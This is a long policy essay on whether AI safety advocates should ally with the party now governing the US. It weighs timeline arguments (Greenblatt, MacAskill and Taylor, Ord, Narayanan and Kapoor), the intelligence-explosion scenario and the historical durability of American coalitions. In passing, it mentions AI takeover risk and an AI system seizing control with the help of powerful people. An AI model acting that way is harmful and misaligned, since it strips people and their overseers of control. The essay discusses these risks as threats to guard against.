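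He also expects an early arrival to be more dangerous, and thinks most useful work does more good where the danger is greater. People who think catastrophe is unlikely overall can reach a similar view, because much of the danger they do see comes from unusually early arrivals. But someone who thinks an early arrival would almost certainly lead to catastrophe could conclude the opposite, because the futures that work might still save would mostly be those where AI arrives later.

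Advocates can also target their work more easily if they plan for short timelines. They know who will be president until January 2029 and which companies lead, and they have a fair idea of the techniques those companies will use. Advocates planning for 2036 have to guess at all of this. Greenblatt adds that people think more practically about problems that are close at hand.

Advocates can switch from short-term plans to long-term ones more easily than the reverse. If little has changed by 2029, they will still have time to found institutions and train people. But if they spend the next few years on training and powerful AI arrives in 2028, they can't get that time back. Greenblatt expects work aimed at short timelines to transfer well and do little harm if timelines prove long.

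Multiplier roughly estimates the overall effect by tripling the weight on the years before 2029, leaving 2029–2036 unchanged and dividing the weight on later years by three. After rescaling to total 100%, Greenblatt's 15%, 25%, 20% and 40% become about 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%. The multipliers come from the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey, and Multiplier says they may be totally wrong.

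They are just large enough to reverse the answer. With a friendly Congress, V becomes 0.044 − 0.024 − 0.016, or +0.004. If the multiplier for the early years were 2.5 instead of three, V would still be negative. If Democrats control Congress, aligning is worthwhile only if the executive makes about 98% of the decisions that matter.

Another problem is that the essay applies the threefold multiplier to a *period*, but the arguments for extra leverage are about *futures* in which AI comes early. In the invented example, tripling the weight of the early-arrival future raises it from 0.25 to 0.75, equal to the weight of the other future. The present term's share is then the average of 45% and 5%, or 25%, whereas tripling the weight of the period alone would have raised it to about 35%. At 25%, V is −0.0125 at best, even with a friendly Congress. So the leverage argument can justify much more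 attention to the present term without justifying a partisan commitment in it.

### The case for longer timelines

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, compares three futures in which AI research and development becomes fully automatic by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. MacAskill and Taylor accept that the 2027 future is more neglected and carries a higher risk of AI takeover, but argue that other factors also matter.

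Both resources and understanding grow with time. The note puts the past growth of the effective altruism community at 10–25% a year. At that rate, its money and people would multiply by between two and six over the eight years from 2027 to 2035. The first thorough analyses of some plausible threats, such as coups carried out with AI, appeared only in the past few years, and another decade could turn up better ways to prevent them.

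Preventing a takeover is worth more if the future that follows is good, so MacAskill and Taylor estimated the chance of a near-best future in each of the three cases, assuming humanity avoids takeover. They multiplied four probabilities: that no tiny group seizes nearly all power, that no other catastrophe happens, that people with good enough values have influence, and that society avoids locking in its mistakes and manages to bargain between different values.

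| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| MacAskill | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

The 2035 future comes out best for both of them, by about 30–50% over 2027. A sudden takeoff in 2027 would leave institutions little time to respond and make it easier for a few people to seize power. By 2045 China is more likely to lead, and they expect that to concentrate power too. (Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 actually multiply to 0.157, which narrows the gap with 2035 but leaves the order alone.)

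The two sets of estimates differ by a factor of three to five, mainly because MacAskill thinks it much less likely that people with good enough values will have influence. Both admit that they could have ranked 2027 first if they had done the exercise on another day, and they consider the idea more important than the figures. Leaving aside how likely each future is, by these estimates someone who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 future should concentrate on 2027 only if they could cut it by at least 1.3 to 1.5 points there.

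MacAskill and Taylor think that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once probably pass this test. Funders may not, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two, so MacAskill and Taylor suggest that funders focus on 2035. For work on improving the future rather than averting takeover, they tentatively favor 2045, because humanity is more likely to survive a later transition and so benefit from the work. Greenblatt is more sympathetic to this last point than to any other objection to his view, but he doesn't currently accept it.

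MacAskill and Taylor observe that safety advocates now have close ties to the leading AI companies, and that those ties matter most if AI arrives soon. The longer it takes, the more likely it is that a government or China will run the decisive project. They expect advocates to have less access to decision-makers in a government project than they now have to company leaders, even after years of building political connections. Political relationships therefore matter more on long timelines, when it is also harder to know which ones will be useful.

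### A spread of work

Ord thinks everyone should have "broad timelines" instead of trying to pick one, because well-informed people have disagreed for years and each of them privately holds a wide distribution. He wants governments, academics and civil society to hedge against early arrival by giving it somewhat more attention than its probability alone warrants, because that is when the world will be least prepared. He suspects that people already working on AI risk have gone past hedging and are close to betting on early arrival.

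Ord gives the example of writing a book, which takes about five years from the first plan to real influence. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so writing the book keeps about 80% of the value it would have if AI were no concern. The problem is also more neglected now than it will be later, which is another, sometimes stronger, reason to prefer quick work. Even so, he guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it is still the best about half the time after all these adjustments.

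Ord also notes that by 2035 there will have been two more presidential elections, and there may be mass unemployment, different leading companies and much stronger public feeling about AI. He concludes that people who take that future seriously should be less willing to compromise their values to please whoever controls governments and companies now. They should also avoid claims that will discredit them if AI takes longer than they predicted. A group that tells one party's officials that everything will be decided by 2028 risks both compromising its values and losing credibility.

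In the comments, Greenblatt agreed with Ord that people should hold wide distributions over timelines and act on them. But he still thought most should focus on short timelines, given their leverage and the sizable chance he puts on them. Another reader disputed Ord's claim that the field hedges well against early arrival, because much of the research on problems other than alignment seemed to assume long timelines without addressing how to solve those problems in a short one.

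Ord and Greenblatt disagree less about the probability distribution over timelines than about how much extra weight to give its early end. For most kinds of work, this disagreement matters only at the margin. It is harder to settle for partisan alignment, because two of the arguments for giving short timelines extra weight apply poorly there. Courting the governing party is not neglected, as Leicht pointed out, and it is hard to reverse. If timelines turn out to be longer, an advocate who adopted one party's identity to prepare for 2028 may have no access to the other party in the 2030s, whereas a safety researcher who prepared for 2028 would still have the research.

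### Party work in months and in years

Much of what people call investing in a party takes only weeks or months, such as briefing an official, drafting a clause, commenting on a proposed rule or preparing a detailed plan that uses existing techniques. MacAskill and Taylor consider such plans most valuable on short timelines. Another party can also adopt a plan, as long as it isn't filled with one side's slogans.

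Other parts of a coalition take years to build, and the steps must happen in order. Recruiting candidates is the clearest example. If a group recruits a candidate for Congress today, that candidate cannot take a seat before January 2029, except through a special election. By Greenblatt's figures, 85% of decision importance will remain at that point, or 56% after the adjustment in Multiplier. A candidate who first wins state office in 2028 and then wins a seat in Congress in 2032 would take it in January 2033, when 60% would remain, or 32% after the adjustment. Forethought therefore recommends backing candidates for state and junior national offices only on the two longer timelines.

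Trusted staff and relationships fall in between. The essay in Multiplier compares starting an entry-level policy job now with spending 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree that makes a person 40% more effective until 2036. With Greenblatt's weights, going straight to work scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60, and the degree scores 1.4 × 45 = 63. With the leverage adjustment, the scores are 87 and about 60, so the degree would have to double the person's effectiveness to be worthwhile.

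Spending two years earning trust inside a party is a similar choice, except that a junior aide does some useful work in the meantime, while the student in this example does none. The aide's gains also depend on the party returning to power, whereas the student can use a degree with either party. To match the degree's expected benefit, a party apprenticeship must therefore either provide a larger boost than the degree or be with a party that is more likely than not to govern after 2029.

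Advocates can't leave all long-timeline work until after the short-timeline work, because nobody can build eight years of working relationships in one year. If a group wants trusted people in government in 2033, some of them need to start soon, even if most of the group's effort goes into the next two years. Students and junior staff are well suited to this, since their influence will peak late whatever they do. A senior adviser who already knows the officials in charge would give up far more by spending 2027 on long-timeline work.

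## Would elections and policy still matter after transformative AI?

The case for investing only in the next few years depends on transformative AI arriving soon and leaving governments with little to decide afterward. If governments still have much to decide, an early arrival could make later elections more important, because the winners would govern a world that already has the technology.

In the earlier example, even a 60% chance of automated AI research before 2029 did not justify joining the president's party, because more than half of the decisions still came after January 2029. An advocate who thinks policy ends when the technology arrives would expect almost none of them to come later.

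### How policy could end at arrival

The argument begins with an intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, starts from the growth of AI research effort, the total useful research done by AI systems. Each year, more efficient models and additional chips let companies run about 25 times as many AI workers of a given ability as the year before, while human research effort grows by about 4%. The faster AI growth has little effect on total research effort while AI does a small part of the world's research. Once AI does as much as people do, the total would begin to grow at close to the AI rate.

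MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that making a century of technological progress in ten years would take at least a 600-fold increase in research effort. They raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. Their conservative scenario, in which companies can no longer enlarge their training runs, still produces a ten-million-fold increase. They conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not, unless the world agrees to slow down.

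Governments would not speed up to match the pace of change. If the events of 1925 to 2025 had happened ten times as fast, the Manhattan Project would have taken three months from its launch to the bombing of Hiroshima, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum in the Cuban Missile Crisis. US congressional elections would still come every two years.

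The next step is lock-in, a situation that is very hard to reverse. A country or company with a brief lead could use it to claim resources or shape international rules before others caught up. A ruler with automated security forces and an automated civil service would depend less on people who might refuse an order. Such a regime could also last unusually long, because it could copy its AI systems with their values unchanged, while human supporters change their minds and eventually die.

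Later governments would inherit the decisions made while AI progress was taking off. Politicians and chief executives usually serve for years, so the people in charge when the takeoff begins would probably stay in charge through the decisive months. Some bargains would also be impossible afterward. The United States and China might each accept a guaranteed share of power and wealth while neither knows who will win the race, but the eventual winner would have no reason to offer one. If all this happened before January 2029, the president elected in 2028 would take office after others had settled the most important questions.

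MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a rapid series of decisions that are hard to reverse, on matters such as new weapons, the rights of AI systems and claims to resources in space. They argue against the view that everything depends on alignment, with AI either taking over or solving all remaining problems. If humans keep control of superintelligence, they write, people "will still be making hugely important decisions", based partly on what they learned beforehand.

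The speed they forecast is also too slow to support the strong claim. A century of progress in a decade would be spread over two and a half presidential terms. If it began at the end of 2027 and went at an even pace, about nine tenths of it would still be to come when the next president took office. The pace could well be uneven, with much of the growth in a short burst. But for policy to stop mattering within the present term, either the explosion would have to be much faster than they forecast, or someone would have to gain an unassailable lead near its start.

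A very fast intelligence explosion would probably need a software feedback loop, in which AI improves its own algorithms and the better AI then finds further improvements, without waiting for new chips. The loop keeps accelerating only if each doubling of research effort at least doubles the software's performance. In March 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse put the odds of this at roughly even. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential, but that the next few years will still bring "momentous, socially destabilizing changes". At that slower pace, several successive governments would have large decisions to make.

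To put these odds into the model, suppose that 95% of the consequential decisions come before January 2029 if policy effectively ends by then, and 15% (Greenblatt's overall figure) if it doesn't. With a friendly Congress, aligning breaks even at about a 30% chance that policy ends before that date. Someone who gives a 50% chance to arrival before 2029, and a 50% chance to a software feedback loop if that happens, gets only 25%, even assuming that lock-in follows immediately. With a Democratic Congress and an executive that makes four fifths of the decisions, the break-even chance is about 77%.

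However, the two probabilities are related, which helps the case for short timelines. MacAskill and Taylor point out that the software loop runs faster than the loops that depend on designing and producing chips, and that AI will probably take over the fastest loop first, so an early arrival is more likely to be sudden. Raising the odds of a feedback loop to 70% for this reason gives 35%, which is enough with a friendly Congress, but only if lock-in follows almost immediately.

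### The same argument about other causes

Effective altruists have similarly debated whether short timelines make it pointless to work on anything except AI. Rethink Priorities' *Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless?* (2025), by Clatterbuck and a co-author, examines three reasons for thinking so. Aligned superintelligence might solve the other problems, misaligned AI might kill everyone, or AI might change the world so much that present plans become obsolete. All three assume that the whole value of the future depends on what happens with AI.

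Each has a counterpart in the claim about elections. The first would be that AI will make politicians' choices unimportant by finding the best policies itself. But people still have to accept a solution, pay for it and change the laws that stand in its way. Rethink Priorities gives the example of HIV. Excellent treatments exist, but political changes in the United States removed much of the support for delivering them, which is estimated to cause 14 million deaths between 2025 and 2030. On contested issues, opponents of a solution will also have AI.

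The second reason, catastrophe, rules out later decisions only if it happens. Someone who gives it a 10% chance should give later years about a tenth less weight, and would need to be very confident of disaster to justify ignoring them.

The third argument also counts against short-term deals. If nobody can foresee the politics of 2032, advocates can't be sure that a deal they make in 2027 will still do any good by then. People have also overestimated the effect of new technology on politics before. In 1951 Bertrand Russell wrote that, unless something unforeseeable happened, by the end of the century human life would have ended, civilization would have returned to barbarism, or a single government would rule the world. None of this happened, and ordinary diplomacy and conventional weapons continued to matter.

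The best reply to Rethink Priorities came from a commenter, who argued that AI can outweigh other work without making it useless. Similarly, the present term could outweigh later elections even if they still matter. Another reader suggested that AI might reduce the value of other work by 50–90%. With a friendly Congress, decisions after January 2029 would have to lose about 73% of their importance on Greenblatt's weights before aligning broke even. With a Democratic Congress and the same strong executive, they would have to lose about 95%. Greenblatt's weights already reflect his view of how much will remain to decide, so these reductions would have to be additional.

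Rethink Priorities answers that AI can also raise the stakes of other work. This seems at least as likely for elections, because an official with powerful AI can do more good or harm than one without it.

### Why adoption could take decades

Leicht expects that even if highly advanced AI arrives by 2028, governments will still have to deal with its deployment and its effects on jobs, economies and the global balance of power. He thinks policy would end only under "a few narrow and contentious models" of AI development, such as rapid recursive self-improvement.

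His own proposals show why such decisions would continue. In a 2026 interview with ChinaTalk, he tentatively supported subsidies for hiring junior workers and preferred higher corporate income taxes to new taxes on AI for replacing lost labor tax revenue. He also warned that a subsidy suited to one level of technology may preserve the wrong jobs at the next. Congress would therefore have to keep revising these policies as AI improved, and each new majority could change them.

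*AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the fullest case for a slow transition. The Knight First Amendment Institute published it in April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they also count as "normal", so a normal technology can still transform the economy. They distinguish four stages: inventing AI methods, developing useful products, adopting those products, and changing organizations and laws in response. Each stage has its own speed limits, so they expect the largest effects to take decades. They offer this as a median outcome and attach no probabilities to it.

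Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, argue that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of failing to modernize it are obvious. A lull or breakthrough in AI progress would therefore be weak evidence for or against their argument.

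*What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) distinguishes four achievements that people often treat as one: recursive self-improvement, humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence. None of them guarantees the others. A company might have AI that builds its own successor and still need 10 to 15 years of clinical trials to bring a treatment to patients. Narayanan adds that existing rules prohibit many productive uses of AI, often for good reasons, and that adoption will require changing some of those rules. If so, adoption is slow partly because it depends on policy, and the slower it is, the greater the number of elections that will influence it.

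His team also tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. The models' accuracy rose sharply, but their reliability, which includes consistency and the ability to recognize mistakes, rose by only five or ten percentage points. This gap helps explain why businesses can't always use what a model can do in a test. It is weaker evidence for a delay of decades, since developers are working on reliability too, and programmers have already adopted coding agents very quickly.

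Narayanan's argument applies "unless and until" a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement changes how AI affects society. By November the group was giving that possibility more attention. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announces a new organization that will, among other things, measure progress toward it. In the group's first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced. The group expects capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still thinks the speed of human and organizational change will determine how quickly AI affects society. It also wants serious reforms of existing institutions, which would take legislation and probably several Congresses.

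Both sides agree that institutions change slowly. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that technology will therefore advance faster than the people who are supposed to govern it can respond. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow institutions to delay AI's impact, because technology has little effect until organizations adopt it. Who is right probably depends on how AI is used. Hospitals and banks have to change before AI can transform medicine or finance, but an army or an AI company can use a new system internally without waiting for the rest of the economy.

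Slow adoption is therefore a good reason to expect jobs, taxes and health care to remain on the agenda for many elections. It protects less against a sudden shift in power, and the chance to set rules on who controls the most capable systems may pass early. MacAskill and Moorhouse think almost everyone in the United States would agree today that no small group should be able to seize the government, but they expect this agreement to weaken once people can see who stands to gain. Advocates working on this problem have good reason to hurry and to seek support from both parties while both might still give it.

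### How AI could affect who stays in power

A coalition's survival also depends partly on the technology, because AI could help a government stay in office or help to remove it.

Today even dictators need soldiers and officials, who can desert them. With loyal automated forces and an automated bureaucracy, a leader could manage with far fewer supporters. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that people already in political office could seize power this way, as could company insiders or foreign enemies. They think this danger would come earlier than that of a takeover by AI itself, since an AI system could take control more easily with the help of powerful people. More advanced AI might not restore the balance later, because the people who had seized power would control it. Within normal politics, a government could also gain a milder advantage if it had much better AI advice than its opponents.

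A leader who can do without most of a coalition can also do without its policy advocates, so this is not a good reason to befriend whoever will govern when powerful AI arrives. In the model, p rises toward 1 while g falls toward zero, meaning that the coalition becomes durable but the alliance becomes worthless. An advocate who strengthened that government would also have helped bring about one of the worst outcomes that AI policy is supposed to prevent.

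AI could also break up the governing coalition. Leicht told ChinaTalk that no Western democracy could remain stable with 10 or 20% unemployment, and that a much smaller rise might upend national politics. He is most concerned about junior white-collar workers. A government can offer a displaced 55-year-old steelworker early retirement, but it has no equivalent for a graduate who can't get a first job. Many voters have children in that position or soon will. Politicians could easily use this to campaign against technology executives who replace workers while staying close to the administration.

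Slow adoption would not necessarily prevent such a backlash. Narayanan's group looked at companies that had blamed AI for layoffs of software engineers, and found that every one was under financial pressure and was using AI as a convenient excuse. Leicht also expects firms to blame AI for layoffs that have other causes. Voters could therefore punish a government for layoffs wrongly blamed on AI, years before AI causes many job losses.

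Leicht is more doubtful about accidents. He thinks cyberattacks remain too abstract for most voters, and he doesn't expect a series of gradually worsening incidents to build support for safety policy. The loss-of-control incidents most likely to prompt action might be so catastrophic that the policy would come too late. Job losses therefore seem more likely to threaten a governing coalition, although a single severe accident could still bring one down.

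A backlash could also leave the Republicans in power but put the populist right in charge of their AI policy. An advocate who had aligned with the accelerationists would then lose most of the alliance's value.

### Why the two forecasts depend on each other

In the earlier backlash example, using averages made aligning look better than it is, at −0.04 instead of −0.05 for the 2029 to 2033 term. Entrenchment makes it look worse than it is. If the president's party has a 50% chance of power when AI dominates politics and a 30% chance when it doesn't, the average is still 40%, but the term contributes only −0.03. So an advocate who treats the forecasts as independent may overestimate the value of aligning if AI topples governments, or underestimate it if AI entrenches them.

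The gain from aligning can change as well. Suppose AI does dominate, and the governing party has a one-in-five chance of entrenching itself. Otherwise, a backlash leaves it with a 25% chance of power. Its overall chance is then 40%, for which the model gives an unweighted value of −0.10. But half of that 40% comes from entrenchment, where the party no longer needs allies, so they have no influence and aligning adds nothing. The true value therefore comes entirely from the backlash case, or 0.8 × −0.175 = −0.14.

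Timelines also depend on politics. A government could slow progress at its fastest point by requiring testing before release, though MacAskill and Moorhouse think such rules would probably need international agreement to work. It could also bring the decisive period forward by removing obstacles. Whoever wins in 2028 may therefore affect how many important decisions are left for the winner in 2032.

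All past American coalitions formed without transformative AI, so their history is most useful for futures in which it arrives late or changes society slowly. Advocates also have the most to gain from a lasting coalition in those futures.

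## How long do American governing coalitions last?

A coalition is a good long-term investment for an advocate only if the party stays in office, its factions stay together and it keeps its position on AI. Any one of these can happen without the others. Democrats controlled the House of Representatives for all but four years from 1931 to 1995. For much of that time the party included Northern liberals, union members, Black voters and white Southerners who defended segregation. But its leaders went from avoiding civil rights in the 1930s to passing the Civil Rights Act in 1964, and white Southerners left over the following decades. A segregationist who joined in 1935 because the party looked strong would have been right about that but still lost the policy he cared about.

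Positions can also change much faster. The 2012 Republican platform favored new trade agreements, and four years later the party nominated Trump, who campaigned against them.

In the model, if there is a 50% chance that a Republican government in 2029 will have changed its position, the gain from aligning falls from 0.2 to 0.1. The alliance is then justified only if the party has at least a 75% chance of governing, up from 60%.

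### The record since 1952

| | How often |
|---|---|
| The president's party loses House seats at a midterm | 21 of 24 midterms since 1934 |
| The House changes hands at a midterm | 5 of the last 6 |
| The president's party keeps the White House when the president is the candidate | 7 of 11 elections since 1952 |
| The president's party keeps the White House with a new candidate | 1 of 8 elections since 1952 |
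| One party holds the presidency and both chambers | 28 of the 74 years from January 1953 to January 2027 |

Between 1953 and 2025 the parties had ten turns in the White House. Six lasted eight years, three lasted four, and one, under Ronald Reagan and George H. W. Bush, lasted twelve. The last three presidential elections have all changed the party in power, which had not happened since the late nineteenth century.

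Unified control, meaning the presidency and both chambers, usually ends sooner. Only three of the nine periods of unified control since 1953 lasted more than two years, not counting a few months in 2001. The last four, under Obama, Trump, Biden and Trump again, all began with a new president and ended at the first midterm. An advocate who joined the Republicans in January 2025 expecting four years of full control was therefore expecting a break from the recent pattern.

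The one-in-eight figure is the most relevant to 2028 because Trump cannot run, but it comes from very few elections, and several were close. The president's party lost by less than one percentage point in 1960 and 1968, and in 2000 and 2016 it won more votes nationally but lost the Electoral College. The record looks better over a longer period. In *Incumbency Advantage in U.S. Presidential Elections* (2008), the political scientist David Mayhew went back to the earliest presidential elections and found that parties had kept the presidency about two thirds of the time when the incumbent ran and exactly half the time when he didn't.

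Based on the historical record, the Republicans have between a 13% and a 50% chance of keeping the White House in 2028, before accounting for the candidates or the economy. The model's fragile case used 40%. Even the top of the range is below the 60% that would justify a partisan bet on the next term.

### Why voters turn against the party in power

In May 2025, Leicht argued that Republicans were a poor long-term bet, partly because American politics is "inherently thermostatic". The term comes from the political scientist Christopher Wlezien, whose *The Public as Thermostat* (1995) compared federal spending on defense and several social programs with surveys asking whether the government was spending too much or too little. When spending rose, support for further increases fell.

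Wlezien's model is a subtraction:

R = P* − P

P* is the amount of policy the public wants, P is the amount it has, and R is how much more it asks for. Pollsters usually measure R. R can change a lot while P* stays the same, just as someone who always wants a room at 20 degrees asks for heating in winter and cooling in summer.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that voters always want AI regulation at level 6 on a scale of 10. If one administration provides level 4, they want two points more. If the next cuts regulation to level 2, they want four points more, and that administration's opponents can campaign on the difference. If Congress then passes a strict law that takes regulation to level 7, voters want one point less, and the advantage moves to the party promising to cut it back. Advocates who see support for regulation rising under a president who dislikes it should therefore expect to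 lose some of that support once they succeed.

This may not apply to AI, for two reasons. Voters can only respond to policy they notice, and very few named AI as their most important issue in 2026. And Wlezien measured what people want from policy, which is only one influence on how they vote.

An older explanation attributes midterm losses to turnout rather than policy. In *Surge and Decline* (1960), Angus Campbell argued that the excitement of a presidential election brings out people who take little interest in politics, and that they favor the winner. Many of them stay home two years later, so the president's party loses seats even if nobody has turned against it. If he is right, a party can do badly at a midterm and recover at the next presidential election when those voters return. If voters are instead reacting against policy, the party has to change course or wait until it is out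 of office. Turnout and reactions against policy probably both contribute.

### Realignments, and predictions of them

Some people who expect a coalition to last believe that voters have permanently changed sides. The classic statement of this idea is V. O. Key's *A Theory of Critical Elections* (1955). Key studied votes in New England towns and found that the elections of 1896 and 1928 each sharply changed who supported which party, and that the new pattern persisted for several elections. He called these critical elections.

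Walter Dean Burnham turned the idea into a theory of American history in *Critical Elections and the Mainsprings of American Politics* (1970). He argued that the parties adapt too slowly to social and economic change, so strains build up until a crisis breaks the old coalitions and a new alignment forms, roughly once a generation. The usual examples are 1860, 1896 and 1932. The next realignment was due around 1968. Republicans began to win most presidential elections then, but Democrats kept the House for another 26 years.

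In *Electoral Realignments* (2002), Mayhew divided realignment theory into 15 claims and found that few held up well against the historical record. He found little evidence that realignments came about every 30 years, the 1896 election didn't stand out as the theory required, and Congress had passed major programs in periods with no realignment. Mayhew thought that wars, recessions, scandals and the parties' own tactics explained more. Voters punish a government for a bad economy whichever coalition it represents, and no one can reliably predict when a recession will come.

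Even if Key was right, his theory is of little help to someone deciding now, because his test of a critical election is that the new voting pattern persists through several later elections. If the 2024 election was critical, nobody will be able to confirm it until well into the 2030s.

People have tried to identify lasting majorities early, with poor results. Kevin Phillips probably came closest with *The Emerging Republican Majority* (1969), which predicted that the South and the fast-growing Sun Belt would make Republicans dominant. Republicans won four of the next five presidential elections but never won the House during that period. Karl Rove, George W. Bush's chief strategist, hoped to build a majority like the one that followed William McKinley's victory in 1896, but Democrats took both chambers of Congress two years after Bush's reelection.

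John Judis and Ruy Teixeira made the best-known prediction in the Democrats' favor in *The Emerging Democratic Majority* (2002). They expected professionals, women and minority voters, concentrated in growing metropolitan areas, to give the party a majority by the end of the decade. They seemed to be right when Barack Obama won in 2008, and the strategist James Carville published *40 More Years* the next year. But Democrats lost 63 House seats in 2010. Judis and Teixeira had warned that the party would still need a good share of white working-class voters, and it lost many of them. By 2015 Judis was writing about an emerging Republican advantage, and Trump later made large gains among Hispanic voters.

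The demographic forecasts in these books were often sound, but the books wrongly assumed that groups would keep voting as they had and that the losing party wouldn't compete for their votes. These are famous failures, so they aren't a fair sample of political forecasts. But each prediction followed a run of good results for the party concerned, which is also when advocates are most tempted to join it.

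### The case for durability

Before 1952, parties held power for long periods. Republicans won 14 of the 18 presidential elections from 1860 to 1928, and Democrats won all five from 1932 to 1948. Each party also held the presidency and both chambers of Congress for 14 straight years, the Republicans from 1897 and the Democrats from 1933. In the model's durable case, the chosen party has an 80% chance of holding power in each later period, close to the Republicans' 78% win rate from 1860 to 1928. Anyone who uses the 80% figure today assumes that another such era has begun.

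Transformative AI might be a large enough shock to start a lasting coalition. The Civil War and the Great Depression shaped party loyalties for decades, and the depression of the 1890s similarly helped the Republicans. But in 1860, 1896 and 1932, the party holding the White House when the crisis came lost the election. If AI causes a comparable upheaval, the opposition party may well build the lasting coalition. An advocate who joins the governing party just before the upheaval would then be allied with the losing party, unless that party uses AI to entrench itself.

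The Senate gives Republicans a more ordinary advantage. Every state elects two senators whatever its population, and Trump carried 31 states in 2024, so a party that won every seat in those states would have 62. Republicans were fairly close to that before the midterms. They had 53 seats, and Susan Collins of Maine was their only senator from a state that Kamala Harris had won (Stanton and Bickerton, 2026, *Midterms map shows Senate before and after*).

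Despite that Republican advantage, Democrats gained nine Senate seats in November, eight of them in states Trump had carried. They won in Texas for the first time since 1988 and in Kansas for the first time since 1932 (Stanton and Bickerton). They also won in Mississippi, which had last elected a Democratic senator in 1982 (Edwards and Skinner, 2026, *Scott Colom makes history with Mississippi Senate win, CNN projects*). Democrats now hold 18 seats in states Trump carried, up from ten. Many of these will be hard to defend in an ordinary year, so the map still favors Republicans in the long run. However, senators serve six years, and of the nine new Democratic seats, only Ohio's, which was filled in a special election, is up again before 2032. To control the Senate in January 2029, Republicans would have to gain six seats and win the vice presidency, whose holder breaks ties.

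The third argument concerns the 2030 census, after which the government will redistribute House seats by population and each state's electoral votes will change accordingly. Texas and Florida are likely to gain seats, while California and New York are likely to lose them. In 2028, a Democrat who won everything Harris won, plus Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, would have exactly 270 electoral votes, the minimum needed for a majority. If the census reduces the combined total of all these states by even one vote, winning them will no longer be enough.

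This is a real handicap, but it starts with the 2032 election, so it doesn't affect who governs from 2029 to 2033. It also depends on the growing states staying Republican. People who move to Texas can vote for Democrats there, and Texas has just elected a Democratic senator. For someone who expects most of the important decisions to come after 2033, reapportionment is a reason to put the Republicans' later chances slightly above even, but it is far from enough to justify 80%.

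### What holds the Republican coalition together

Even if Republicans keep the White House, the people who make their AI policy may change. Leicht wrote in 2025 that "happenstance" and a single uncontested leader had brought the tech right and the economic populists together, and that no one could know who would win the succession. Leicht found the party divided over what "winning the AI race" means and over two other questions.

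One question is how many jobs the coalition would give up for faster progress. Vice President JD Vance has tried to satisfy both the tech right and the populists by insisting that AI won't cause mass unemployment, which works only as long as it remains true. Leicht expects the pressure to protect jobs to win by default if white-collar layoffs begin, though he thinks some 2028 candidates will still side with the technology companies because they want the companies' money and American supremacy.

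The other question is who should control the technology. Many conservatives distrust the large companies, which they accuse of censoring them. But only large companies can afford to build the most advanced AI, so the alternative is a more powerful government, which conservatives also dislike. Leicht thought the party could put off this choice while company leaders got along with Trump personally.

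By late 2025, prominent Trump allies were publicly opposing the administration's attempt to stop states from regulating AI (Weigel 2025, *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*). Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman, wrote that states must keep the right to make their own AI laws. Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies blamed Sacks, whose interests he called "fundamentally misaligned with the base". Earlier that year, all but one Senate Republican had joined the Democrats in voting against preempting state AI laws.

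That vote is better evidence than the quotations, because politicians in one party often criticize each other without changing what the party does. Here, almost every Republican senator voted against something the president's AI adviser wanted, less than six months after the coalition took power. An advocate who had aligned with "the Republicans" on preemption would in practice have sided with the White House against Senate Republicans.

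The party could stay together despite the split. American parties nearly always contain factions that disagree, partly because the voting system disadvantages anyone who leaves to form a third party. The New Deal coalition was far more divided than today's Republicans, yet it won elections for decades. But the split does threaten the party's position on AI, because either faction could set that position after Trump, even if both stay in the party.

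### What the 2026 midterms can show

As of December 2, Democrats had won at least 259 of the 435 House seats, with a recount in Minnesota and two runoffs in Louisiana still to come (Skinner, *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*, 2026). They will have 56 Senate seats, including two independents who sit with them, up from 54 in the early count (Hanson, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*, 2026). Their gain in the House stood at 44 seats by late November, compared with 40 at Trump's first midterm in 2018 (CBS News, *Democrats reach historic House majority not seen since 1992*, 2026).

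Anyone who bet in mid-2025 on Republicans keeping Congress was wrong. Leicht had written that the party was "not unlikely to lose the midterms", which was right but too vague to earn much credit. Lintz had expected the House to change hands but gave the Democrats only a 20% chance of taking the Senate. Their Senate win doesn't show that the forecast was bad, since events with a 20% chance happen one time in five. But someone planning around the most likely outcome, a divided Congress, would have been unprepared.

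The defeat counts against the idea that a lasting Republican era began in 2024, but less than its size suggests. Democrats lost both chambers in 1946, in the middle of their own long era, then won them back and kept the presidency two years later. To use invented numbers, suppose an advocate had thought there was a 25% chance that a durable coalition had formed, and that a durable coalition would lose both chambers at its first midterm 10% of the time, compared with 25% for a fragile one. After the defeat, the advocate should lower the chance of a durable coalition to about 12%.

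A midterm is an even weaker forecast of the next presidential election. Between 1946 and 2018, the president's party lost 40 or more House seats in seven midterms. Two years later, it kept the White House three times and lost it four times. Good midterms are no more reliable. Democrats gained seats in 1998 and lost few in 2022, then lost the presidency both times. The economy may change in two years, and a presidential election will bring out many people who skipped the midterm. Trump did well with such voters in 2024, although they may be less enthusiastic about another Republican.

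The three recoveries offer Republicans only limited reassurance, because Harry Truman, Bill Clinton and Obama were all sitting presidents who ran again and could change course themselves. The president's party lost in 1960 and 1968, when it had to nominate someone else after a defeat on this scale.

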